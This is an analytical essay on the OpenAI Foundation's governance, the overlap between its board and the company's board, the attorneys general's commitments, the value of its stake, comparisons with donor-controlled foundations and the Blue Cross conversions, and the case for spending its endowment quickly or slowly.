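Of the eight people on the Foundation's board when the restructuring closed, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who led the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020, had run a very large grantmaker. Bret Taylor, the chair, runs the AI startup Sierra. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, and Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Paul Nakasone is a former head of the National Security Agency, and Adebayo Ogunlesi built a large infrastructure investment firm. Nicole Seligman was Sony's general counsel, and Zico Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon.

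Seven of the eight also had a vote on the company's board. Kolter attended its meetings without a vote because he chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and the attorneys general wanted the committee's chair to stay off the company's board.

In the example of Marl, five parties each had one power over the children's money. The Foundation's directors have four of those powers. They hold the shares, set the rate of spending, choose the recipients with help from their staff, and decide who joins or leaves their board. The fifth, the power to go to court over the Foundation's mission, belongs mainly to someone else.

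The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years and said he hoped to help the safety committee reduce that risk. He also said that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. His appointment gives the board more expertise for supervising the company, but he said nothing about grants, which the same small group also has to handle.

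The attorneys general had given the Foundation a year to have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board, and Christiano joined seven weeks before that deadline. His statement refers only to the nonprofit board. If he has no seat on the company's board, his appointment meets Delaware's condition. California's wording is slightly different and calls for another "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, his appointment isn't enough, and one of the original seven directors has to leave the company's board.

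The board has also hired people to run the programs. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the work on diseases, previously oversaw more than $500 million of science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, formerly an OpenAI vice president, leads the work with nonprofits. Zaremba's position is the most awkward, because his program may fund tests that embarrass the company he helped start. He knows the technology unusually well and has publicly urged rival labs to test one another's models, but an outside researcher might still hesitate to send him a proposal for a harsh study of ChatGPT.

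The board began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had not named one by late June. Until it names one, the program heads have no full-time superior who could argue with the board about how much to spend.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

California and Delaware could both have sued to stop the restructuring, California because OpenAI operates there and Delaware because the charity is incorporated there. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) set these out in a 28-clause memorandum that both sides signed. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

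The commitments mostly protect the Foundation's control of the company. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that vote on directors, apart from some exceptions for one existing class of shares. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of an AI model. On safety and security, company directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its technology and staff for free. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

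Some of these protections last only as long as the Foundation wants them. The memorandum allows the Foundation's board to give up the Class N shares, which carry control of the company. The board would have to give California at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to sell the company, change its mission or seriously weaken the Class N rights. The attorney general could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan, but has no right under the memorandum to veto it. To stop it, the state would need to persuade a court before the notice period ends, or undo the deal afterwards.

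Both states call the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors "sole", but neither uses that word for its power to remove them. This small difference may be important because it leaves room for other shareholders to have a say in dismissals.

Neither state's published list of commitments covers how fast the Foundation must spend. California's 28 clauses contain no minimum payout, no deadline for the $25 billion and no rule for dividing grants among causes. The Foundation must carry out its charitable purpose, and its directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the mission. If they held the shares for 20 years and gave away very little, an attorney general could argue that they had broken those duties. But the directors could reply that they were waiting for the shares to grow, and courts usually give boards wide discretion on such questions.

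The states also have interests of their own. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them in this case as "all of humanity", but only Delaware's residents, about a million people, can vote for its attorney general. California's memorandum opens with praise for the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state. It requires the same 21 days' notice for moving the headquarters out of California as for selling the company.

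The attorneys general have regular access to the people in charge. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its mission every year. California relied on OpenAI's information when it agreed not to object. It made the agreement conditional on OpenAI having disclosed everything material, and could reopen the matter if OpenAI had not.

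### Whether the Foundation really controls the company

Critics argue that the Foundation controls OpenAI only on paper. Transformer noted that the two boards were virtually identical and that the directors largely deferred to Altman. If the Foundation had decided to dismiss the company's whole board, seven of its eight original directors would have been dismissing themselves. Even if the Foundation only asked for free use of an expensive AI system, the same seven people would be responsible for both the charity making the request and the company paying for it.

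The critics' strongest evidence is what happened in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, most of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. D'Angelo is the only member of that board who still has a seat. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last once employees and investors opposed it. The 2025 restructuring did little to change that balance, since employees can still leave and the company still needs investors' money.

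OpenAI says it put the same people on both boards to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and the company's commercial success together. This reasoning has some merit, because a charity with a separate board might learn about a decision too late to change it, whereas these directors take part in the company's decisions. OpenAI also counts every director in its original list except Altman as independent, and Altman reportedly took no shares in the new company. The overlap alone doesn't prove that the directors put profit first.

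The attorneys general asked for some separation but accepted most of the overlap. California required two directors to stay off the company's board, and required those who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their duty to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer helps give the training, which is an odd choice because the training is meant to teach directors when to put the charity ahead of private interests. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the two offices had acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence.

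The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict, which even a fully separate board would face. *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* describes the Foundation as having two main jobs, giving money away and acting as a moral compass for the company. Delaying a profitable model for safety reasons might lower OpenAI's value by 10%, which would cost the Foundation about $14 billion, or 14 years of grants at the current rate. The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' finances in safety decisions should cover this case, because the Foundation is itself a shareholder. But the rule would be hard to enforce, since a director worried about the grant budget could give a different reason for opposing the delay.

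Taylor presents the link between the company's success and the Foundation's wealth as an advantage, because a more valuable company means more money for good causes. The old profit caps also tied the charity's income to the company, but the charity would have received money only if profits became enormous. The Foundation's wealth now rises and falls with OpenAI's valuation, so directors can see right away how much money caution costs the Foundation.

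### Whether the stake was worth enough

The other main complaint is that the nonprofit got too little for what it sold. Transformer reported Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have given the nonprofit more than half of the company, because it was selling its claim on the trillions of dollars OpenAI might earn if advanced AI went well. The value of the Foundation's ordinary shares at the end of 2025 implies that the whole company was worth about $540 billion, so half would have been worth about $270 billion. By that standard, the Foundation was short by roughly $100 billion, even after counting its $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

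OpenAI responds that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's board, which then approved the terms unanimously. It also points to the warrant, which would give the Foundation more shares if the company did exceptionally well. The warrant is a better defense than the unanimous vote, because most of those directors were also responsible for the company's side of the bargain. It starts to pay at about the level where the old caps would have been worth far more to the Foundation than a 26% stake. How much of that difference it makes up depends on the number of shares it covers.

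The attorneys general also looked at the price. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as its own adviser and made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of its three priorities. Moelis's involvement is probably the most reassuring thing either side has offered in defence of the price, since the bank was working for the state. But Delaware's announcement gave no valuation. California's agreement not to object relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit from a financial point of view, a lower standard than requiring the best price the nonprofit could have got.

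The comparison also depends on control, because a buyer normally pays extra for it. OpenAI's first plan would have removed the nonprofit's power over the company. Under pressure from the two attorneys general, OpenAI changed the plan and the nonprofit kept that power, so it had no reason to demand payment for it. This helps justify the 26% stake, but only to the extent that the control is real. If the board will never overrule the company, the Foundation got a worse deal.

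People outside the negotiations can't settle the question with the published figures, because the answer depends on a forecast of OpenAI's profits. Publishing the advisers' valuations and the warrant's terms would at least let them check the assumptions.

Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought the best-known legal challenge to its move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't establish that 26% was a fair price. It also doesn't limit the two attorneys general, who remain best placed to sue if the Foundation neglects its mission.

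## Donor control: who decides in a foundation

A donor who gives money to a foundation can't take it back, but can often still decide how the foundation uses it. American law requires donors to give up ownership of the money but does much less to limit their influence over it.

### How donors keep their influence

A donor's most direct way to control a foundation is to choose its trustees. Many foundation boards fill their own vacancies, so the founder picks the first members and they pick their successors. Her preferences about who should serve can therefore shape the board for decades. The foundation's written purpose also limits what the board can do. If the founder in Marl had left her money for sailing lessons, no panel of parents could have spent it on a clinic. A broad purpose gives the board more freedom, which suits a founder who plans to serve on it.

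The Gates Foundation is the best-known case of founders who stayed in charge. For about 15 years its only trustees were Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett, its other major donor. Buffett made his gifts conditional on at least one of the Gateses remaining active in the foundation's work. He resigned in 2021, the year the couple divorced, and in 2022 the foundation expanded its board to include its chief executive and several outsiders. The new trustees could question the founders in a way that employees could not. But the founders had spent two decades building the foundation's staff and strategy, and they were also the trustees of the separate trust that held the endowment.

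The Ford family lost its influence over the Ford Foundation. Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, started the foundation in 1936, and the family gave it most of the shares in the Ford Motor Company. Those shares carried no votes, so the family kept control of the company. The foundation began selling its shares to the public in 1956 and parted with the last of them in 1974. By then outsiders dominated the board, and the foundation was a major funder of civil rights work and public-interest law. Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, resigned as a trustee in 1976. He called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that little in its work acknowledged this.

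The Ford case is partly encouraging for money pledged to humanity, since it shows that a foundation can become independent of its donor. But the public didn't choose the new direction either. Power passed from the Ford family to trustees who appointed one another, and to their professional staff.

### Who can object

American courts usually refuse to let a charity's beneficiaries sue, because none has a better claim than the others and a charity open to lawsuits from anyone would spend its grant money on lawyers. The state attorney general can sue, and a director can usually sue fellow directors. The IRS, the federal tax authority, can impose penalties or withdraw a charity's tax exemption. Donors can sometimes enforce conditions they attached to a gift, though states differ.

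Elon Musk's lawsuit shows the importance of "standing", the legal right to bring a case. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that the judge thought she had the power to block OpenAI's restructuring if Musk had standing. The two attorneys general clearly had standing, but chose to negotiate.

Members of the public do better when a regulator opens a formal proceeding. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) describes several that began when nonprofit health insurers wanted to become commercial companies. In Washington State, the insurance commissioner let more than two dozen people and organisations present evidence and cross-examine witnesses in the case over one insurer, Premera. In Georgia, nine consumer groups went to court over a conversion and won a settlement worth an estimated $70 million, according to Governing's *Stinging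 the Blues*. Groups in Colorado argued that a new foundation should have received $160 million instead of $155 million, but lost on appeal.

### The rules of 1969

Congress tightened the law on private foundations in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. According to the IRS, one aim was to limit people's ability to keep control of a business by moving much of it into a foundation. Without such a limit, a family could take the tax advantages of a gift and still run the company through the charity.

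The Act's ban on self-dealing stops a private foundation from buying from, selling to or lending to its insiders, even on terms that favour the foundation. Insiders include major donors, directors, their close relatives and companies in which they hold large stakes. The foundation may still pay them reasonable sums for necessary work. Anyone who breaks the rule owes a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year, rising to 200% if they refuse to undo the deal. An insider company can buy back its own shares from the foundation only if it offers every shareholder the same terms. If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation and the law counted OpenAI as an insider, this condition would restrict the foundation's ability to sell shares back to OpenAI, one of its easiest ways to raise cash.

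The 20% limit on business holdings applies to the combined voting stock of a foundation and its insiders, so if insiders own 15% of a company's voting stock, the foundation may hold only 5%. A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift has five years to sell the excess, and the IRS can allow five more if the gift is unusually large. After that, the foundation owes a tax of 10% of the excess's value, and then 200% if it still doesn't sell.

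Public charities, including the OpenAI Foundation, escape both rules. Donor-advised funds escaped the limit on holdings until 2006, when Congress extended it to them.

If the limit did apply, and insiders held no shares, the Foundation would have to cut its 26% stake to 20% by selling about $32 billion of the $140.2 billion in ordinary shares it held at the end of 2025. The first tax for missing the deadline would be about $3.2 billion, and the second about $65 billion. The law allows up to 35% when an unrelated party effectively controls the company, but the Foundation probably wouldn't qualify. In a 1981 ruling, the IRS accepted that exception when one outsider held the other 65% of the votes, but not when several unconnected outsiders held them. Microsoft, the largest outside shareholder after the restructuring, had only about 27% of OpenAI.

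The Class N shares would be a bigger problem. The IRS measures a foundation's holding by its share of all the votes, and only these shares carry the right to appoint OpenAI's directors. By that measure, the Foundation's holding might be close to 100%, and selling $32 billion of ordinary shares would not fix that.

OpenAI would have a reasonable defence. The US Treasury's *General rule; purpose*, the regulation that introduces the limit, applies it only to businesses "not substantially related" to the foundation's charitable purposes. A charity whose mission concerns advanced AI could argue that building advanced AI is the mission. But a business does not count as related merely because the foundation needs the income or does good with the profits, so OpenAI would have to show that the business itself serves humanity. That is easier to argue for safety research than for selling office software.

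Congress has accepted foundation ownership in one other case. Since 2018, a foundation may own all the voting shares of a company that gives its entire profit to charity, an exception written with the food company Newman's Own in mind. Most of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't qualify because it owns too little of its company and too many of its directors also sit on the company's board.

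### Danish foundations that kept their companies

Denmark has no equivalent of the 20% limit, and foundations control several of its largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds a little over a quarter of the shares in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk but about three-quarters of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation similarly holds a minority stake in the company it controls.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation also pays for diabetes research and treatment centres. These grants benefit patients and may well benefit Novo Nordisk, which sells diabetes drugs. They are therefore little evidence of what the foundation would do if good research threatened the company's sales.

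Economists have studied these firms because in theory they should do badly, since a foundation has no owners who get richer when profits rise and its directors therefore have less reason to push managers. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen tried to explain why earlier studies had found Danish foundation-owned companies to be about as profitable as others. They compared 113 such companies with one another from 2003 to 2008, measuring how separate each foundation's board was from the company's management, partly by counting the people who served on both. Companies did better when the two were more separate. Hansmann and Thomsen interpret this to mean that a separate board behaves more like an owner, because it judges the managers' results instead of defending its own decisions.

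Thomsen and three colleagues later found, in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish firms. A patient owner would want these results, although replacing managers less often could also mean that nobody is putting pressure on a poor chief executive.

This research shows that a charity can control a company without ruining it. It doesn't prove that foundation ownership makes companies better, since founders may have been more willing to set up foundations for firms that were already solid. The studies also mostly measure success by profit and survival, which don't show whether a foundation would make its company give up profit for the public good. That is the main reason for OpenAI's structure. The finding on distance is the most useful one here, and it counts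 against having nearly the same people on both boards.

### What happened to Blue Cross of California

The closest American precedent for OpenAI is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its business into a commercial subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993 and sold 20% of the subsidiary to investors. State regulators at first allowed this without requiring the insurer to give anything to charity. They then changed their minds, arguing that the public had supported the insurer through decades of tax exemption.

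Blue Cross offered $100 million over 20 years, but Gary Mendoza, the state official in charge, turned this down. In September 1994 the insurer proposed to put its entire 80% stake in WellPoint, then worth $2.2 billion, into a foundation. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Plans to Use $2 Billion for Foundation* (1994) reported that all 19 of the insurer's directors would become directors of the foundation, under a chairman who also sat on WellPoint's board. Mendoza objected to the conflict of interest. A Blue Cross executive replied that almost anyone they could appoint would have "an ax to grind".

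Mendoza largely got his way. The final deal in 1996 put $3.2 billion into two foundations. The state hired consultants to advise on the company's value and on how to run the foundations, and executive search firms helped find directors for the larger one, the California Endowment. The smaller one, the California HealthCare Foundation, took the WellPoint shares with instructions to sell them and pass on most of the proceeds. It could sell gradually because the 20% limit doesn't cover its type of nonprofit.

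The California HealthCare Foundation owned 80% of WellPoint in 1996 and 43% by June 1997. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998) reported that a sale of 7 million shares in spring 1998, worth about $470 million, was due to reduce its stake to 33%. By the time of its 1999–2001 report, *Health Care in California*, the foundation had sold all its WellPoint shares and sent a net $2.5 billion to the Endowment.

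The foundation also had to give up votes before it finished selling its shares. Under the California HealthCare Foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997), it could directly hold shares with up to half of WellPoint's votes until May 1999, then up to a fifth, and later less. Any shares above the limit went to a trustee, who had to vote them as other shareholders voted on most questions.

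Missouri went further when its Blue Cross insurer converted. A new foundation received 80.1% of the company, but RightCHOICE Managed Care's *Voting Trust and Divestiture Agreement* (2000) required it to reduce its stake to below 50% within three years and below 20% within five, with some extensions possible. The foundation could keep slightly less than 5% of the votes and had to hand the rest of its votes to a trustee. It also couldn't propose anyone for the company's board.

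Both companies did well enough to make the shares valuable. A few years after the deal, *Governing* reported that WellPoint's share price had roughly tripled and that the company had become the country's fourth-largest health insurer. The foundation missed part of that rise on the shares it sold early, as usually happens when investors spread their risk. By then the two foundations had more than $4 billion between them and had granted over $600 million. The California Endowment's *Building a California for All* now reports assets of $4.1 billion and lifetime grants of more than $2.9 billion for the Endowment alone.

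California did well partly because Mendoza spent most of his three years in office on the case. *Governing* found that Nevada got only $1.5 million for a children's health foundation because regulators let the insurer's assets leave the state without valuing them. Virginia received $175 million and put it towards public debt. Wisconsin's insurer gave $250 million to two medical schools, with no independent foundation to decide whether that was the best use.

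A foundation that was independent of the company could still come under someone else's control. Colorado's governor had the new foundation's bylaws changed so that he could appoint its directors without any community process. After consumer groups protested, the two sides agreed that a seven-member community committee would nominate three people for each vacancy and the governor would pick one. The governor can remove his appointees only for good cause. The directors appoint the committee, so the arrangement is slightly circular. The purpose of the money was usually harder to change. *Health Philanthropy in California* (Ferris and Graddy, 2001) found that founding documents legally limited the programs of 85% of the conversion foundations it reviewed.

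KPBS (2025) reported that Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to follow the Blue Cross model and make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. The attorneys general instead left the assets with a board whose members mostly also run the company. The table compares how each arrangement would affect the Foundation's $140.2 billion of ordinary shares, the part of the $167 billion that it could already sell.

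| Arrangement | Least the Foundation would have to sell | Who would vote the shares it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Public charity, as now | Nothing | The Foundation |
| Private foundation, with no exception | About $32 billion within five years | The Foundation, up to 20% of all votes |
| Missouri's agreement | Slightly over $32 billion within five years | A trustee, apart from just under 5% of all votes |
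| Blue Cross of California | All $140.2 billion, over about five years | No one, since it would keep none |

The national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which owned the brand and wanted the companies to be independent of the foundations, required the voting limits in California and Missouri. This complicates the precedent, though OpenAI's critics rarely mention it. The limits protected the insurers from the charities at least as much as they protected the charities from the insurers. The new foundations gained money and freedom but lost the power to tell an insurer how to treat its customers.

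### Living on one company's shares

The OpenAI Foundation kept that power, and with it a financial interest in OpenAI's success that affects both its grants and its supervision of the company. Suppose it gives $50 million for research that leads to stricter liability laws for AI developers, and the laws lower OpenAI's value by 1%. The Foundation's shares would lose $1.4 billion in value, 28 times the grant. A foundation of the same size with 1% of its money in OpenAI would lose $14 million on those shares.

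This could influence even directors who aren't greedy. They could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation will do more good, and find that proposals like this one always seem premature. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because a foundation doesn't publish a list of the grants it decided not to make, and researchers who expect a refusal may never apply.

A foundation in this position might also favour grants that help its company. Obsolete predicted in May 2025 that OpenAI's nonprofit would spend most of its money buying OpenAI services for other nonprofits and governments. The first two rounds of community grants don't fit that prediction, because recipients didn't have to spend the money on OpenAI services. But those grants posed no threat to OpenAI. A better test would be whether the Foundation ever funds work supporting laws that the company opposes.

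The best argument for accepting the conflict is that control lets a foundation do things that grants can't. A foundation that had sold all its shares could fund critical reports on a dangerous AI model but couldn't stop its release, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt one. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, counted that power among its "silver linings". A health foundation could tolerate losing control of an insurer because it could still pay for clinics. OpenAI's mission concerns the technology the company builds, so the Foundation would lose much more by giving up control.

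This argument works only if the Foundation would use its control against the company's wishes. In January 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the nonprofit was acting under the "effective control" of its own subsidiary, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Policy Questions Prompted by OpenAI’s Restructuring*. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of OpenAI, reports that by October 2026 the Foundation's board had grown to 11 members, only two of whom were not also on the company's board.

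The Class N shares carry control and the ordinary shares carry nearly all the money, so two charities could divide them. One could keep the Class N shares and the safety committee. The other, with different directors, could take the ordinary shares, sell them over several years and make the grants. The first would lose nothing by delaying a profitable model. Once the second had sold enough shares, it could fund OpenAI's critics without putting most of its wealth at risk.

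The split would have drawbacks. A controlling charity with no financial stake might be careless about whether the company survives, and it would need its own secure budget so that it didn't depend on OpenAI for lawyers and technical staff. Investors might also pay less for shares in a company whose controlling charity had nothing to lose from a lower price. That would reduce what the second charity could raise, though it would be a fairly good sign that investors expected the controlling charity to use its power.

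## Perpetuity: how fast a foundation spends and who can change its purpose

Whoever holds the OpenAI Foundation's ordinary shares has to decide how quickly to spend them. Waiting may leave more money for later, but it also leaves the same few people in charge of it for longer. If a fund receives no new gifts, its size follows a simple formula:

next year's assets = this year's assets × (1 + return − payout rate)

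A fund that earns 7% and pays out 5% grows by 2% a year, so after 50 years it is about 2.7 times as large. If it earns only 3%, it shrinks by 2% a year and has about 36% of its money left after 50 years. The fund keeps growing as long as its return stays above the payout rate.

The table applies four spending plans to the Foundation's $167 billion, assuming the money earns 5% a year after inflation and the Foundation could spend all of it. Amounts are in today's prices.

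| Plan | Spending per year | Spent in 20 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a year, the Foundation's first target | $1 billion | $20 billion | $410 billion |
| 5% a year | $8.35 billion | $167 billion | $167 billion |
| Spend everything over 20 years | $13.4 billion | $268 billion | $0 |
| Spend everything over 10 years | $21.6 billion | $216 billion | $0 |

At 5% a year, the Foundation could give away its entire present wealth by the mid-2040s and still have all of it.

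### The 5% rule

Congress requires private foundations to pay out a minimum each year so that they can't collect gifts, invest them and never spend anything on charity. The minimum is slightly below 5% of a foundation's investments, as the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* explains. The foundation takes the average value of its investments over 12 months, subtracts 1.5% for the cash it needs to operate, and multiplies the rest by 5%. It can then subtract the tax it paid on its investment income. On $167 billion, the minimum would be about $8.2 billion before subtracting that tax.

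A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out each year's minimum, or it owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall. A foundation with an $8.2 billion minimum that made only $1 billion of grants would face a first tax bill of about $2.2 billion. A foundation that pays out more than its minimum can count the excess towards its minimums for the next five years.

Grants make up most of what foundations count toward the minimum payout, but the law also lets them count reasonable administrative costs, buildings used for charity and some investments with a charitable purpose. According to the IRS, a grant to another private foundation usually doesn't count. Without this restriction, two foundations could meet the minimum by passing the same money back and forth every year.

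Public charities have no minimum payout, and neither do donor-advised funds, since each account legally belongs to a public charity. A private foundation can therefore put money into a donor-advised fund and count it as paid out, even though the fund doesn't have to spend it. In the Asterisk discussion, Rob Reich said the OpenAI Foundation could lawfully meet its own $1 billion target in the same way. Alexander Berger suspected that the Foundation would say it wasn't allowed to.

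Reich called these funds a scandal, partly because the charities that manage them earn fees on money that stays invested. Berger was less worried and put their average payout at around 20% a year, well above the minimum for foundations. But a lot of money could sit idle even at that average. If one account pays out 40% and another of the same size pays nothing, the average is 20%, and the industry doesn't publish figures for each account.

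### When the whole fund is one company's shares

Shares in a single AI company are unlikely to return a steady 5% a year. If the Foundation committed to the 20-year plan and OpenAI's value halved in the first year, then grew by 5% a year, the Foundation would run out of money in the eighth year.

Paying a fixed percentage would prevent this, since 5% of a smaller fund is a smaller sum, but the recipients would then absorb the loss. A laboratory that has hired 40 researchers can't easily dismiss 20 of them when OpenAI's value falls. The 12-month average in the private-foundation rule softens these swings only a little. The Foundation could protect its grantees better by keeping several years of grant money in safer investments. Three years at $13.4 billion a year would require about $40 billion held outside OpenAI.

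If OpenAI pays no dividends, the Foundation can fund grants only by parting with shares. If it parted with 5% of its remaining shares each year, it would have about 36% of its original shares after 20 years, and its stake would fall from 26% to about 9%. Its wealth in dollars might not fall, because the remaining shares could have risen in price. It would keep the same control over the company through its Class N shares, but with a much smaller financial interest. Anyone worried that the Foundation's wealth discourages caution would consider the smaller interest an improvement.

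### The case for spending sooner

Julius Rosenwald, who became rich running the retailer Sears, Roebuck, was the best-known opponent of perpetual endowments in the 1920s. He thought donors were bad at guessing what later generations would need, and expected those generations to have wealthy donors of their own. He also believed that trustees with a permanent fund became cautious and bureaucratic. His own fund, which helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South, had to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years early.

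The Gates Foundation plans to close by 2045 and spend about $200 billion before then. McIntire, a critic of the new AI philanthropy, puts this at $10 billion a year. On a similar schedule, the OpenAI Foundation would spend about a third more each year than the Gates Foundation, which has had 25 years to build its staff and programs.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell has made the most developed argument for waiting. Most donors want to see results soon, so they pay for today's needs and leave less for later ones. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, modelled funders who differ in patience and found that, in various circumstances, the patient ones invest everything for long periods before spending. Trammell also helped develop the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which began with $1 million and aimed to raise $100 million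 (Inside Philanthropy, 2021). At 5% a year after inflation, the first million would grow to about $131 million in a century without new donations.

Waiting to spend helps only if the money grows faster than the cost of doing good. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year and the cost of saving a life rises by 3% a year as the cheapest opportunities disappear. After 20 years, the fund could save about 47% more lives than it could today. If the cost rises by 8% a year instead, the fund could save about 43% fewer.

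*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that the people who receive money can also invest it. If poor families received $10 billion today and put it into shares that returned 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. Few would wait that long, but if they would rather repair a roof or pay school fees now, a donor who wants to help them needs a good reason to overrule that preference. Trammell's best reply is probably that people who haven't been born yet can't invest anything, and only a fund that waits can help them directly.

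### What fast AI progress changes

A patient fund can also fail because humanity destroys itself before the money is spent, or because people become so rich that they no longer need it. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* discusses both possibilities as objections to waiting. Fast AI progress makes both more likely.

Paul Christiano estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years, or slightly more than 5% a year. If such a catastrophe would make a foundation's money useless, the risk alone would cancel a 5% annual return. Someone who accepts that estimate would need to expect much better returns to justify waiting to spend.

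The prospect of great wealth is a reason to spend sooner on problems that the wealth would later solve anyway. Berger's organisation, Coefficient Giving, made this argument in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It generally expects transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, to reduce the need for aid to poor countries. That future wealth won't help a child who needs a malaria vaccine this year. The same argument supports Rosenwald's belief that later generations could look after themselves, but only if the wealth reaches everyone. If it stays with the owners of AI companies, many people could still be poor.

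AI strengthens one of Trammell's arguments. He told Vox that the Patient Philanthropy Fund would do the most good after a "really sharp spike in need" or a fall in other funding. Sudden mass unemployment would be such a spike, and OpenAI's shares might be worth the most in the years when AI is replacing the most workers. This would justify a reserve for the next decade or two, but it gives little support to a fund meant to last centuries.

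A 10-year plan therefore suits the Foundation better than a perpetual one if its directors expect transformative AI soon. It would be odd to plan grants for the 2070s while telling investors that AI is about to transform the economy. Reich made a similar point about Anthropic's newly wealthy staff, who he said would give quickly if they had the courage of their convictions. A director who expects slower progress could reasonably choose 20 years.

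### Whether anyone can use the money

Spending $21.6 billion a year would help only if people could use it well. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, started a debate about this with an essay on AI's coming "third wave" of American philanthropy. According to the technology news site TNW, she estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for charity. Giving away 10% a year would mean spending $37 billion.

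Reich thought this might be far too high, because rich people have usually given away only 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, the same $370 billion would produce between $3.7 billion and $5.6 billion a year. McIntire went further and called the sums "imaginary", because they rest on valuations that outsiders can't verify and that people selling shares have reasons to inflate. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compared the excitement to earlier waves of enthusiasm, including the one over the Giving Pledge.

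Even the high estimate looks less extraordinary next to what governments and ordinary donors spend. Berger said that $40 billion a year would add less than 10% to American charitable giving and would roughly equal the cuts to US foreign aid in 2025. The Center for Global Development (CGD), an American think tank, argued that donors could spend even more than that on global poverty. CGD's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* suggested paying for programs that large organisations already run:

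- Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, could use $4 billion to $5 billion to expand malaria vaccination by 2030.
- The International Rescue Committee treats about 600,000 children a year for severe malnutrition and could reach 10 million within five years, at $450 million a year.
- GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people, spent about $100 million on its international programs in 2024 and said it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years.

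More money could save a great many lives, going by these numbers, but the amounts are far below $50 billion a year. GiveDirectly's $1.4 billion would be less than 3% of that. CGD reached the full $50 billion with very rough calculations that include some one-time and multi-year costs, and it acknowledged close ties to some of the organisations it recommended. Its own *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education* was more cautious and said that charities delivering services in person struggle to grow.

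Donors won't run out of people to help, since CGD estimated that continuous cash payments to everyone in extreme poverty would cost roughly $500 billion a year. But they may run out of organisations that can reach those people, and especially of cheap ways to save lives. This is happening at Coefficient Giving. In July 2026 it raised its funding for programs recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion for the year. To find enough places for its money, it also lowered its standard for health grants from a year of healthy life per $50 spent to one per $100.

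A donor can still do a lot of good at a price of $100, and that price may fall again if charities have time to grow. In September, Coefficient Giving asked whether the field had enough leaders and "concrete, fundable plans". It offered up to $10 million each to people developing new funds, and from $10 million to $50 million or more to those ready to operate. According to its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it wants each fund to eventually be able to use at least $100 million from other donors. If each fund used $100 million a year, the OpenAI Foundation would need 134 of them to spend $13.4 billion in a year.

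Spending on AI safety is harder to expand than spending on poverty relief because it has no equivalent of sending people cash. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran an essay contest that asked what the OpenAI Foundation should do. According to the contest question, reproduced in Dominic's *More Answers to the Dwarkesh AI Essay Competition*, nobody seemed to have a concrete idea of how to spend hundreds of billions to "make AI go well". The Foundation's two largest programs, disease research and AI resilience, both depend on experts who take years to train.

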